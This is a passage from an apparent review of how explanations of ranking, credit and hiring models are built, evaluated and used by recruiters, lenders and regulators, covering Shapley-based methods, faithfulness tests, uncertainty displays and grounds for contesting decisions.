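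The importance of the university also rose on a list of international candidates, where the model had to use it to compare grades. A high attribution is therefore a reason to investigate but does not prove bias. Heuss and colleagues also knew about the bias because they had built it in. An employer checking a vendor's product would have to notice the pattern without knowing what to look for.

Kendall's tau treats a swap at the bottom of the list like a swap at the top, although a recruiter may never reach the bottom. Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, use a standard measure of search quality instead, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It gives credit for each relevant item and reduces the credit further down the list:

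$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{j} \frac{\text{gain of the item in place } j}{\log_2(j+1)}$$

An item in third place earns half the credit it would earn in first. The NDCG is the list's total credit divided by the highest total that any order could achieve. Calculating it requires a relevance figure for every item, but nobody has a verified figure for how suitable each job applicant is. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest inferring relevance from the ranking model's own scores or from users' clicks, but they acknowledge that clicks can bring in existing biases.

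Chowdhury and colleagues find that RankingSHAP breaks basic rules for Shapley values, including the rule that contributions must add up to the total, while Heuss and colleagues maintain that it inherits those rules from SHAP. Much of the dispute seems to be about which total to use. In the two-person example, the contributions add up to tau, but they would not add up to a measure of how good the ranking is.

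Chowdhury and colleagues also tested RankSHAP in a user study. They gave 30 participants sets of five short passages, with bar charts from one of several methods showing which words had mattered to the ranking. Participants had to put the passages in the model's order and guess the search query. Agreement with the model's order, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.56 with RankSHAP, 0.52 with RankingSHAP and 0.23 with random charts. The similarity of the guessed query to the real one was 0.69, 0.58 and 0.30 respectively.

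Participants clearly learned something about the model from the charts, though RankSHAP's lead over RankingSHAP in the first task was small. They also did better than chance with random charts, which suggests that they drew on what they already knew. The study measured how well people could reproduce a ranking, but a recruiter has to recognise when a ranking is wrong. Someone can reproduce a bad ranking perfectly without noticing that it is bad.

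### Explaining one candidate's place

Applicants usually want to know about their own result. RankingSHAP can measure how far one candidate moves in the ranking, but it changes every candidate's inputs to do so. ShaRP, also introduced in 2024, changes only that candidate's inputs. It can explain a candidate's score, rank, presence in the top *k* or position relative to one other candidate.

These outcomes can have different explanations. Texas A&M is 34th of 189 departments in the computer science ranking. Interdisciplinary research contributed most to its score, and theory slightly reduced it. Systems research contributed most to its rank, moving the department up 20.8 places from a starting point of 94.5, the middle of the list. Artificial intelligence moved it up 19.5 places, interdisciplinary research 18.7 and theory 2. The results differ because a higher score improves a department's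 rank only if the department overtakes another. A recruiter explaining a shortlist of ten would need the top-*k* version, because an input may move a candidate from 400th to 200th without putting them on the shortlist.

Pliatsika and colleagues tested rank and score explanations on 13 people at a university, who each answered 22 questions about the ranking. The seven with rank explanations got 73% right and the six with score explanations got 67%. The rank group was also slightly more confident. These groups are too small to establish that one kind of explanation is better, but comments from the score group suggest why rank explanations might be. Several participants struggled lower down the list, where nearly equal scores gave them no sense of the departments' positions.

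In later research, Standke and colleagues (*The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, 2026) use Shapley values to calculate how much each weight in the ranking formula contributed to the outcome, which could help an administrator who sets the weights. They prove that a weight's exact contribution is often much harder to compute for membership of the top *k* than for a candidate's position, although sampling approximates both well.

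Attributions are less dependable when inputs are strongly correlated, as age and years of experience often are. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), an order of importance should be faithful to the model, stay the same when the developer retrains the model, and settle which of any two inputs matters more. The paper proves that no order can do all three when inputs are correlated in this way, because one version of the model may rely on one input and the next version on the other. A vendor's update could therefore change the main reason given for an applicant whose file had not changed. A recruiter who has to defend that reason might prefer software that reports the two inputs as tied.

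An explanation may also leave out an input. *Explaining Rankings with Hidden Group Bonuses* (Yan, Shetiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a university that ranks applicants on two test scores and adds an undisclosed bonus for those from disadvantaged backgrounds. One applicant with scores of 6.0 and 3.2 comes fourth, while another with 6.9 and 4.2 comes seventh. No positive weights on the two tests can explain that order. The paper's method searches for weights and group bonuses that reproduce the whole ranking, and can handle lists of around 300,000 entries.

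An auditor could use it without access to the model. If the rules require the same bonus for everyone in a group, and no such bonus reproduces the ranking, the institution may have broken its rules. The auditor would first have to rule out that the institution used something more complicated than a weighted sum.

### What would change the order

A counterfactual explanation of a rank has to identify a change that would move the candidate past someone else. In the earlier example, A trails B by 0.06. Either a skills rating just above 0.8 instead of 0.6 or a grade just above 0.8 instead of 0.5 would put A ahead. More experience alone would not be enough, because even the maximum of 1 would add only 0.05. This assumes that B and the other applicants stay the same.

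Counterfactuals are more complicated when the change affects every candidate, as when a recruiter asks what would happen if she removed a requirement from the job description. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (2025) points out that such a change could lower every item's score and leave the order unchanged. A counterfactual search should therefore look for changes in position. *Why This, Not That?* (2026) looks for the entries in a user's profile whose removal would make two recommended items swap places. In recruitment, the equivalent explanation might be that candidate B ranks above candidate A because the job description asks for a particular programming language.

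Such explanations may be easier to find for some positions on the list than for others. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (2026) compared several methods for recommender systems and found that some could displace lower-ranked items more easily than top-ranked ones, while others worked about equally well at every position. Lower-ranked items are likely easier to displace partly because scores are often closer together further down the list. An applicant just below the cut-off may then receive an explanation that names one small change, even though an equally small change in a rival's file could also have reversed the result.

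### How firm a position is

A ranked list doesn't show how far apart its items are. In *Local Stability of Rankings*, Campbell and Moskovitch (2026) measure how much an item's data would have to change before its rank changed substantially. In a fictional ranking of universities, the top one would fall to third with four fewer papers on computer systems, but it would fall to fourth only with 17 fewer. The top three therefore form what Campbell and Moskovitch call a dense region, a group of near-equals whose order can change with small changes in the data. A student with offers from several universities in the same dense region could reasonably choose by location instead of rank.

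This measure varies one item at a time and assumes that the data on all the others are correct, so it may make positions look firmer than they are. *Humble AI in the real-world* takes a different approach to recruitment. In that paper, Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) worked with a commercial hiring platform and allowed every candidate's score to vary. Their software hides random parts of a candidate's profile and scores it again, many times over. It then draws one of these scores for each candidate, ranks them all, and repeats the draw to find how often each candidate takes each place. If candidate *i* takes place *j* with probability *p*, two figures summarise the result:

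$$\text{expected rank}_i = \sum_j j\,p_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{entropy}_i = -\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij}$$

Entropy measures how widely a candidate's possible ranks are spread. A candidate who always ranks 10th and one who ranks 1st half the time and 19th the other half both have an expected rank of 10. The consistent candidate has an entropy of zero, while the other has a higher entropy and may deserve a closer look.

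The researchers ran this on real job specifications with pools of 1,000 anonymised candidates, assuming a recruiter would see 50. Most candidates were indistinguishable, and the best formed clusters. Ranking by expected rank produced very different lists from the usual ranking. For 15 of the 16 jobs reported, fewer than a third of the people who appeared on either list appeared on both.

This doesn't show which list was better. Hiding parts of a profile tests how sensitive the score is to missing information, and a candidate's score could be stable and still wrong. In a simulation with a known true order, averaging over the uncertainty recovered that order better than a single noisy score. But Nair and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true order for real applicants.

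Their prototype lets recruiters switch from the ordinary list to one sorted by expected rank, with a second table of high-entropy candidates. The researchers discussed it for half a day with 30 recruiters, human resources professionals and policy makers, who were receptive to the idea but raised several problems. One participant feared that recruiters would blame candidates for uncertainty that came from the model. Others explained that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews and often infer from a CV qualities that software misses. They also expected that users would need training. The discussion did not test whether anyone made better decisions with the prototype.

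*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested forecasts with nurse-scheduling experts, who were significantly less confident in their decisions when the display included uncertainty. Their confidence was not significantly related to their performance, so lower confidence did not mean worse decisions. It is unknown whether recruiters would react the same way to ranks shown with uncertainty.

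Software could also leave candidates unranked when it can't separate them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, recommends ranking candidates only when the evidence is sufficient and they are far enough apart. Otherwise the system should request a missing fact, show a tie or leave the decision to the recruiter. A tie would give her a reason to compare A and B herself, though she would still have to justify her choice.

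### The part of the list nobody opens

The explanations so far help with candidates the recruiter looks at, but she never sees most of the candidates in a large database. At Jobindex, the Danish job portal, recruiters can search more than 180,000 CVs. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 recruiting jobs there and found that recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per job and contacted about 23 people. Most of the CVs are irrelevant to any one vacancy, but the recruiter cannot know how many suitable people she missed.

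In high-volume recruitment, the unseen group includes people who applied for the job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Each position attracted 2,404 applications on average. The software did not recommend 41.8% of applications, which the researchers treat as rejections because employers with so many applicants were unlikely to consider those people further. Recruiters with smaller pools may still consider low-ranked applicants. The paper cites earlier research in which recruiters shortlisted between 18% and 31% of applicants from the bottom half of the ranking.

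An explanation beside each name can help a recruiter notice a weak candidate whom the software placed high, because she has that candidate's file open. She can still miss a strong candidate whom the software placed low if she never scrolls down that far. The prototype by Nair and colleagues partly addresses this with a second table, which brings up uncertain candidates from further down the list. Recruiters can choose how many to include.

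Training data may also fail to show that the software ranked a strong candidate too low. Jobindex trained its recommendation system on replies from people recruiters had contacted. Someone they never contacted could not reply, so the data would contain no sign that the system had overlooked them.

The list also omits anyone a business rule removed before the ranking, such as an applicant without a work permit. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* advises developers to keep these filters separate from the score and to show where each rule came from and who may override it.

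Recruiters may not realise how much a list leaves out or what determines its order. In the interviews for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, two recruiters believed that the ranking reflected only their own search criteria. None of the recruiters interviewed considered whether they could tell if a list was skewed. Researchers have also begun to test professionals' understanding directly, as in *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), which studied HR managers and a recruitment dashboard.

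Searching beyond the list may help more than explaining it. Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters reached the most gender-balanced set of candidates, after allowing for qualifications, when they first looked at the recommendations and then searched the database themselves. The recommendations alone were the least balanced. Recruiters chose whether to use the recommendations for each job, often based on its difficulty and industry, so differences between the jobs may explain some of the effect.

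## What developers test in an explanation and what users need from it

Suppose a hiring platform gives each applicant 5 points per year of relevant experience and 20 points for a certificate, and recommends anyone with at least 50. One applicant has the certificate and nine years' experience at two firms. The software reads only the latest job on her CV, records two years and gives her 30 points. The explanation beside her name correctly shows how the software reached that score, with 10 points for two years' experience and 20 for the certificate.

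A developer checking whether the explanation matches the model would be satisfied. The recruiter wants to know whether the software is right about this applicant, and it isn't, because it misread her CV. With nine years' experience, the applicant would have 65 points and a recommendation. The explanation could help reveal the mistake, but only if the recruiter compares it with the CV. If the software had read the CV correctly but the formula had left out a skill the job depends on, nothing in the explanation would look wrong.

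Developers have several ways to test whether an explanation matches a model. None of them establishes whether the model is right about a case.

### Removing inputs

A developer can test faithfulness by removing inputs and measuring how the output changes. If an explanation names the inputs that mattered, removing them should lower the score, and keeping only those inputs should preserve it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several such tests, including these two:

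$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x \text{ with only } R)$$

Here *s* is the model's score for the outcome, *x* is the full input and *R* is the set of inputs included in the explanation. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict when a feature is enough to produce a score but not necessary for it. For example, a model might give an insurance claim a fraud score of 0.9 if it is large *or* arrives soon after the policy starts, and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose a claim is both large and early, and the explanation names only its size. Without the size, the score stays at 0.9 because the claim is still early, so comprehensiveness is 0 and the explanation fails that test. With only the size, the score is also 0.9, so sufficiency is 0 and the explanation passes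 that test.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that tests of this kind can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that no single test suits every purpose, because requiring an explanation to be faithful does not specify what it claims about the model. Whoever chooses a test has to justify that choice by how people will use the explanation.

Their main example is the American credit refusal notice. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons it lists by Shapley values, calculated against an approved reference profile. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk, measured in log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons cites late payments and inquiries.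 Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4. If someone had misreported the applicant's credit use, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking each factor by the effect of correcting it alone would fix this notice but fail for the insurance claim, where correcting only the size or only the timing changes nothing, so both factors would score zero. As Shanklin and colleagues note, Regulation B still applies after the CFPB withdrew its AI circulars in 2025. However, the regulation does not settle which method a lender should use.

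The developer must also choose what replaces a removed input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier research in which the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the replacement. If the replacement is unrealistic, the score may fall simply because the model was not trained on such inputs.

### Small changes and scrambled models

An explanation that changes completely when an applicant's income rises by €1 would be hard to defend. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, measure stability by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the output:

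$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\lVert \phi(x+\varepsilon) - \phi(x) \rVert}{|f(x+\varepsilon) - f(x)| + \delta}$$

Here *f* is the model's output, φ is the list of attributions, ε is a small change to the input *x*, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower values mean greater stability. The division allows for cases where the model's own output changes sharply. A lender's model may treat applicants aged 24 and 25 very differently, and a faithful explanation should then differ too. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) warns that stability measures can unfairly penalise explanations for changing.

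The format of the data can alter an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the same model with a numeric input in its original form and grouped into bands, as when a lender records an age of 34 as 30–39. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in up to 94% the SHAP values changed substantially while the class stayed the same. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on the same input. LIME therefore seemed less sensitive to banding, but its random variation was larger than SHAP's.

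A randomisation check tests whether an explanation depends at all on what the model has learned. In the best-known version, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model. They replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the highlighted areas before and after. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed the check because their maps changed.

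The maps that failed looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. Such a map could convince a radiologist because it traces the outline of a lung, even if it shows nothing about the diagnosis. In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained models on data with shuffled labels. These models memorised their training images and could only guess on new ones, yet some of their maps still looked plausible.

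Later researchers have been more cautious about the check. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some of the failures may have come from the experiment's tasks rather than the methods. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a revised version that averages results over noisy copies of the input. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the check only as a complementary diagnostic. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) applied several tests to two methods for medical images and found that the model's accuracy after randomisation would have made both look faithful, although one was less closely connected to the model. An explanation that passes the check depends on the model in some way, but it may still describe the model badly.

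### When methods disagree

Developers often run several explanation methods on one prediction and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which one explanation showed bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal.

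The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. A recruiter or loan officer with less training would probably not do better.

Some of these conflicts arise from differences in what the methods measure, not from errors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains one such difference, between two common versions of Shapley values. An interventional value shows how the prediction would change if someone set an input to a baseline value. A conditional value shows how the expected prediction changes once someone learns the input's real value. The results differ when inputs are correlated. If older applicants usually have more experience, age can receive a nonzero conditional value even though the model uses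 only experience. Someone investigating age discrimination would need to know which version the vendor used.

Disagreement between explanation methods can also be useful. *XALIGN* (2026) shows the results of several methods together and treats conflicts between them as a reason to investigate a case before acting on the prediction. These conflicts may arise where inputs interact or where the model had few similar cases to learn from. This approach is closer to what a professional needs, but agreement between methods doesn't prove that the output is right. In the hiring example, every method could report the misread two years of experience.

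The choice of method can determine which model looks most dependable. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared three chest X-ray models of similar accuracy. They measured how much each model's heat maps from before a final stage of training overlapped with those from after it, using 2,430 images that all three models had classified correctly both times. An overlap of 1 means the maps highlight identical areas. InceptionV3 scored higher than DenseNet201 with a method called LayerCAM (0.777 to 0.699) but lower with Grad-CAM++ (0.643 to 0.690). A vendor could publish whichever result favoured its product, and Elangovan and Ting want regulatory submissions to name the method.

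### Hiding what a model does

A dishonest developer could build a model that deceives explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. These methods test a model on altered inputs, many of which don't resemble any real person's data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model can detect these inputs and give them harmless answers while discriminating against real applicants. The explanation then describes the harmless behaviour.

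*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. But in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) survey more than 300 publications and conclude that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model treats groups fairly, even when nobody is trying to deceive. A regulator who suspects discrimination would do better to examine the model itself and compare its results for real applicants.

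### Evaluation with people

None of these tests involves anyone who has to make a decision. In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim described three levels of evaluation, which differ in how closely they resemble actual use.

| Level | Who takes part | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people | Nobody | Removing inputs and measuring the change in score | Whether the explanation matches the model |
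| Simplified tasks | Often volunteers | Guessing what a model will predict | Whether people understand the model |
| Real tasks | The intended users | Fraud analysts reviewing transactions | Whether people make better decisions |

Researchers rarely test explanation methods with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method, and 128 of those reported a human study. A keyword search can miss studies, but this one would have to have missed a great many to change the overall result.

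The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed used explanations to understand their own models and then to describe those models to customers and managers. Someone debugging a model needs faithfulness above all, because an unfaithful explanation could lead them to fix the wrong part.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether developers' measures predict what users think of an explanation. They compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. One version did best when the researchers removed inputs and another did best when they restored them, but participants found both confusing. Explanations that concentrated on a few inputs, which designers often assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software,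 so they had little commercial reason to look for this result.

User ratings cost less to collect than evidence about decisions, but they can't replace it. In the same study, conditional Shapley values raised participants' confidence the most compared with no explanation, but did not improve their accuracy. A company that relied on confidence ratings would have chosen this method and might have considered the problem solved. Clear explanations can still be worth having, because people can't check an explanation they don't understand. But users can rate an explanation as clear whether the output it explains is right or wrong.

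### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) summarises the objection that post-hoc explanations are unstable and often unfaithful, and offer no formal guarantee of accountability.

If a simple explanation matched the model in every case, the organisation could use it instead of the model. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and the recruiter can't tell whether the current applicant's case is one of them. With a readable scorecard, the developer doesn't need to test how well a second model imitates it, and nobody has to choose between LIME and SHAP.

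An interpretable model also helps someone who contests a decision. Leonelli argues that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model. With a scorecard, a rejected applicant could point to experience that the software misread or dispute the number of points the scorecard awards for each year, and the employer would then have to defend the actual rule.

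One objection to simple models is that, as Krishna and colleagues note, complex models such as deep neural networks are often more accurate. A less accurate model that wrongly refuses more loans would be worse for the people refused, however well the lender explained its decisions. How much accuracy a simple model loses depends on the task, and several studies have found simple models that predict as well as complex ones. A lender can build both and compare them on its own data before accepting that it needs the complex model.

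For some tasks, no simple alternative exists. Leonelli accepts much of Rudin's criticism but observes of large language models (LLMs) that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". Leonelli proposes using the language model to extract facts from documents and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, to reason from them. In a benefits case, the variables might include income, residence and employment status. A caseworker could inspect that reasoning, but the language model could still misread a document, as the software in the hiring example did. Leonelli acknowledges that translating text into the network's variables is an unsolved problem.

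*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether people use a model well when they can see how it works. The 3,800 participants were recruited online. The model predicted apartment prices using a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw its weights, while others saw only its predictions. For the main comparison, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices.

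People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions on ordinary apartments more closely than other participants did, although the average participant would have been more accurate by simply following the model. In the first experiment, they also expressed more confidence in the model than people who saw the eight-input version without its weights, but this did not affect how closely they followed it.

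The researchers then showed participants a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was much too high. Participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to that price than those who could not, even though the weights exposed the mistake. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

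Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the unusual apartment. When some participants in the fourth experiment saw a message pointing out the odd layout, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. This supports their suspicion, but someone had to know which cases were unusual to write the message.

The participants were members of the public with no professional responsibility for the outcome, and an estate agent might have noticed the third bathroom at once. The experiments are also limited evidence against Rudin. The researchers varied how they presented the model, but every version was interpretable, so the results can't show that a black box would have been a better choice. They do show that displaying a calculation is not enough to make people check it. An employer that uses a scorecard so that auditors and applicants can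 examine it would still need to test what recruiters should see on screen.

### Scoring explanations against the AI Act

Companies also need to know which methods might satisfy the law. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten post-hoc methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. They then decided which properties each article of the Act requires and averaged the ratings accordingly. SHAP came first for Article 86, for Articles 13 and 14, and for the technical documentation under Article 11.

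The following scores for Article 86 are ratings expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. Anchors is a method that explains an output with a short if-then rule.

| Property | SHAP | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Robustness | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Brevity | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

Anchors ranks second overall because its short rules raise its average, even though it received the lowest possible rating for stability, which the researchers consider mandatory under Article 86. A court might still find that an explanation that changes from one run to the next fails the requirement, however brief it is.

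The ratings are also uncertain. The researchers asked ChatGPT for initial estimates, then revised them all using the published literature. SHAP received 4 out of 5 for stability, which is hard to reconcile with how much its values changed when researchers grouped a numeric input into bands. The ratings are also only relative to the ten methods compared, which do not include interpretable models that make the prediction themselves.

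Sovrano and colleagues present the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. They did not test the methods with users, although compliance with Article 14 depends on what the people overseeing a system can do with its output.

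## How a professional can tell that a recommendation is wrong

A recruiter can notice that software has recommended the wrong person only if she has something to compare the recommendation with, such as a transcript, a phone call or her own knowledge of the job. Professionals find errors in five main ways, and an explanation helps more with some than with others.

| How the error comes to light | Example | What an explanation can add |
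|---|---|---|
| The professional verifies the answer directly | The software lists an applicant as a licensed electrician, but the public register has no such licence | The evidence for the answer, which can make checking much quicker |
| An input is false | The software recorded two years' experience instead of nine | The value the software used and how much it mattered |
| A relevant fact lies outside the model | A caller to a child-protection hotline describes a danger that appears in no database | A list of the model's inputs, which helps the professional work out what is missing |
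| The stated reason conflicts with what the professional knows | Asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely | The reason itself |
| Equally good models disagree | Half of the retrained versions of the software rank A above B | Very little, because it describes only one model |

### Checking the inputs

In the earlier example, software scored applicants A and B on experience, skills and grade. B ranked first by 0.79 to 0.73, and a comparison of the two showed that the grade contributed most to B's lead. Suppose B's university marks on a different scale, and the software wrongly converted an average grade to 0.9. The correct figure is 0.5, which gives B a total of:

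$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.71$$

A should therefore have ranked first. As with the misread CV, the explanation was faithful, and it gave the recruiter a good reason to look at the grade. But a mistaken 0.9 looks exactly like a correct one, so she can find the mistake only by opening the transcript and checking which scale the university uses.

An attribution can also draw attention away from the field that most needs checking. B has less experience than A, so experience counted against B in the comparison, and the recruiter has no obvious reason to check it, even though it has the largest weight. B would lose the lead if the true figure for experience were 0.68 instead of 0.8, an error of only 0.12. To have the same effect, the grade would have to be wrong by 0.3 or the skills rating by 0.2. A counterfactual for each input would show her how large an error would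 change the order, though she would still have to judge which errors were likely.

### What a strange explanation proves

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that an explanation that looks wrong to a professional doesn't prove that the recommendation is wrong. For example, a loan officer might learn that the bank's model would have approved a rejected applicant if he had asked for more money, but the rejection could still be correct.

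They distinguish two ways in which a decision can be incorrect by the decision maker's own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so rejecting someone who would have repaid is *normatively incorrect*. But the bank can't know this in advance. It has to estimate the chance of repayment from the applicant's features and choose a cut-off for the risk it will accept. A decision is *epistemically incorrect* if it differs from the one that the applicant's true features warrant at that cut-off. The two correct decisions are:

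$$d^*(i) = y_i \qquad\qquad d(x_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(Y=1 \mid x_i) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here 1 means approval, *y* is 1 if person *i* would repay, *x* stands for the person's true features, and τ is the cut-off. The first formula gives the normatively correct decision and the second the epistemically correct one. The bank's actual decision uses an estimated probability and the data on file, either of which may be wrong.

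A decision can be incorrect in one way and not the other. A loan to someone with a secure job and few debts may be epistemically correct even if she later loses the job and defaults. Conversely, if the recruiter's formula is sound, inviting B instead of A because of a false grade is epistemically incorrect, even if B would have been the better employee.

Freiesleben and colleagues examine what an explanation proves when it conflicts with intuition. They trained a decision tree on 800 German credit records and found the rejected applicant closest to approval. This applicant had requested 1,344 in credit, but the model would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also showed that a larger request improved the applicant's chances.

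A loan officer would reasonably think that requests for 1,344 and 1,382 are similar enough to deserve the same answer. If she is right, the model must be wrong about one of them, but she doesn't know which. It may have been right to reject the actual request for 1,344 and wrong to approve the hypothetical one for 1,382.

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up example. Each applicant has a single feature *x* between 0 and 1, the true chance of repayment equals *x*, and the cut-off is 0.5. A faulty model estimates the chance as 2*x* below 0.5 and as 2 − 2*x* from 0.5 upwards, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. It rejects an applicant at 0.2, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved one at 0.26. The officer is right that such a small difference should not matter. But the model should reject both, so its mistake is approving at 0.26, and it was right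 to refuse the real applicant.

LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. For an applicant at *x* = 0.6, the model's estimated chance of repayment falls as *x* rises, although the true chance increases. LIME would show this accurately, and the officer would be right to find the relationship absurd. But the model correctly approves this applicant and everyone within 0.1 of him, even though its estimated probabilities are wrong.

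An if-then rule from Anchors can conflict with a reason the officer considers sufficient for approval, such as large savings. If both apply to enough similar cases, the model must decide some of those cases wrongly, but the case in front of her may not be one of them.

All these results assume that the officer's intuition is correct, and sometimes it isn't. For example, a bank has good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, and a very high income can come from irregular self-employment. Most models also make errors on some cases similar to any given applicant's, so proving that such an error exists is only weak evidence that the decision is wrong.

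### Evidence for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues believe that three kinds of evidence warrant a reversal: a false input, a relevant fact that the model did not use, and disagreement among equally good models.

To show that a false input matters, the recruiter has to show that B's grade is wrong and that the correct grade changes the result. She can check the second point by running the software again with 0.5. Freiesleben and colleagues want the people affected by a decision to have limited access to the model so that they can run such tests too. They assume that the model is right when its inputs are right, but an employer who keeps using the model can hardly deny this.

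A fact outside the model can undermine a decision even when the model made the best use of its inputs. For example, a student flagged for cheating by software might produce dated drafts of her essay. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that an ideal predictor with more evidence makes no more errors on average than one with less. The proof holds when the cut-off is 0.5. With a stricter cut-off, more evidence can increase errors, because a cautious bank may reject more people who would have repaid. Professionals are also not ideal predictors. They have to judge how much a new fact should count, and they may give it too much weight.

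Disagreement among equally good models is called *predictive multiplicity*. Developers make many choices that the data can't settle, such as the random starting point for training. Different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose a vendor trains ten such models, and three recommend an applicant while seven do not. If the applicant deserves a recommendation, seven are wrong, and if not, three are wrong. The chance that a randomly chosen model is epistemically incorrect about this applicant is therefore at least

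$$\theta = \min\{\text{share of models that recommend the applicant},\ \text{share that do not}\}$$

which the vendor would estimate here at 0.3. This minimum can never exceed 0.5, so it can't by itself show that a decision is more likely to be wrong than right. An even split is a strong reason for a person to look at the case again, but a weaker one for reversing the decision automatically.

Agreement among the models would not prove much either, because the calculation assumes that the inputs are correct. Ten models that all used 0.9 for B's grade might all rank B first, even if that grade was wrong. The recruiter can't run this test herself, because the vendor would have to train more models.

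### The faults that counterfactuals can expose

Whether an explanation is useful also depends on what someone needs to prove with it. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), the test is whether a counterfactual gives a person enough evidence to demand a review, which requires less evidence than overturning the decision.

By that standard, counterfactuals can expose discrimination. If an applicant would have received an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged, he has good grounds for a review, even if he was not the best candidate. This does not contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, who deliberately set aside ethical objections.

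A professional would need to receive the right counterfactual to detect discrimination. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a man who is not white, but accept her if she were a white man. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. An organisation could also withhold counterfactuals that would embarrass it.

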